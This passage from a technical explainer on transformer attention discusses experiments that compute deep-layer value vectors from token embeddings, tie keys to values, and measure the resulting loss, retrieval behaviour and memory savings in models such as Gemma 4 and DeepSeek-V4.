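A milder restriction keeps all three matrices but gives one of them a different input. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed the values in the last third of the layers from the token's initial embedding instead of the current residual stream. In each of these layers, a given token then has the same value in every text, while its query and key still depend on what earlier layers have added.

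They also tried copying the first layer's values, which likewise depend only on the token, and learning a separate value vector for each vocabulary token in each layer. The table gives the loss on held-out text in bits per byte, for models with 12 and 24 layers.

| Source of the values | Layers changed | 135M | 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | none | 0.854 | 0.722 |
| Token embedding | last third | 0.845 | 0.719 |
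| First layer's values | last third | 0.847 | 0.718 |
| Learned table | last third | – | 0.714 |
| First layer's values | all | 0.872 | 0.741 |

Removing context from the values in deep layers didn't hurt and even helped slightly. The version with token embeddings is the fairest comparison, because it has almost the same parameters and computation as the standard model. At 780 million parameters, it averaged 0.259 on 21 benchmarks, against 0.260 for the standard model. The version with a learned table scored higher, at 0.272, but the table adds many parameters. This version's layers also need less computation, so it could train on slightly more text for the same total computation.

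Adding the ordinary values back did not lower the loss at 135 million parameters, which stayed at 0.845. In that version, the same W_V reads a weighted sum of the residual stream and the token embedding, and training pushed the stream's weight towards zero in several layers.

This fits the known heads of GPT-2 small fairly well. The last third of that model begins at layer 8, and the name-mover and copy-suppression heads in layers 9 to 11 mainly need their values to carry token identity. But the four S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, at the edge of that range, and their values carry a position signal that earlier heads wrote. The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that copies the letter "B" from "1945" couldn't work with context-free values either. It would have to attend to the letter itself or run in an earlier layer.

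He and colleagues' results imply that values in deep layers can do without information that queries and keys still receive. The results don't prove that queries and keys need it, because He and colleagues didn't also try computing those from the embedding. In a suggestive experiment on models with K=V, Kang (2026, *Memory Attention*) added a learned vector for each token to the values, keys or queries, one at a time. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 29.82 with the vector added to the values, 32.63 for keys and 33.17 for queries, compared with 31.84 for a standard model without such vectors. Adding token identity seems to help the values, which a head copies, but not the queries and keys, which it matches.

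Kang also tested whether a separate value matrix is still useful when the values include token vectors. Perplexity was 29.89 with W_V and 29.82 with keys in its place. Using only the token vectors as values in every layer gave 32.94, worse than the standard model, which is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that early layers need context in their values. Combining keys and token vectors would make sense for an induction head, because the key supplies "the previous token was A" and the token vector supplies "this token is B".

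Rotary encoding helps a head take distance into account when matching queries to keys, but if the values are built from rotated keys, the copied vector also depends on the position it came from. When Kang built values this way, perplexity rose from 29.82 to 30.79.

However, a small change in average loss can hide a serious failure. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) replaced the stored keys or values of ordinary models with synthesised ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the keys raised the loss by 0.386, while replacing the values raised it by only 0.017. In a retrieval test on Mistral 7B, though, the model with synthesised values didn't recover the exact content from any of 16 documents, even though it still attended to the right passage. Most tokens can be predicted without exact retrieval, so this failure barely affects the average loss.

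### Released models with tied keys and values

Tying keys to values can save memory when a model generates text. The model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and this cache can be large. K=V can halve it, but Q=K doesn't shrink it because queries aren't stored.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models, some of which reuse keys as values, and cites Kayyam and colleagues for the idea. The three larger models, with 12, 26 and 31 billion parameters, do this in their global layers, which can attend to the whole text, but not in their local layers, which attend only to nearby tokens. The two smallest models don't do it in any layer. According to Google's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, the purpose is to reduce memory use in long contexts.

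In the 31-billion-parameter model, this affects 10 of 60 layers, according to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026). In these layers, rotary encoding changes 128 of the 512 numbers in each key, and the rest are identical to the value. Storing both therefore takes 640 numbers instead of 1,024, which matches the 37.5% saving that Google DeepMind reports.

Global heads in this model are also twice as wide as local ones, with 512 dimensions instead of 256. By the stacking argument above, a tied head of that width has room for everything a standard 256-dimensional head could match and copy, ignoring position encoding. The report doesn't say whether the width was chosen for this reason.

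*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses compressed attention layers that merge the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one vector, which all query heads use as both key and value. The heads can then differ in what they attend to and copy only through their own query and output matrices.

These models show that tying works at a much larger scale than the 1.2 billion parameters Kayyam and colleagues tested. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 96.4% on RULER, a test of long-text retrieval and reasoning, with texts of 128,000 tokens, although its local layers can attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. But Google DeepMind doesn't report results for a version with separate values, so we don't know how much tying hurts Gemma 4's performance, if at all.
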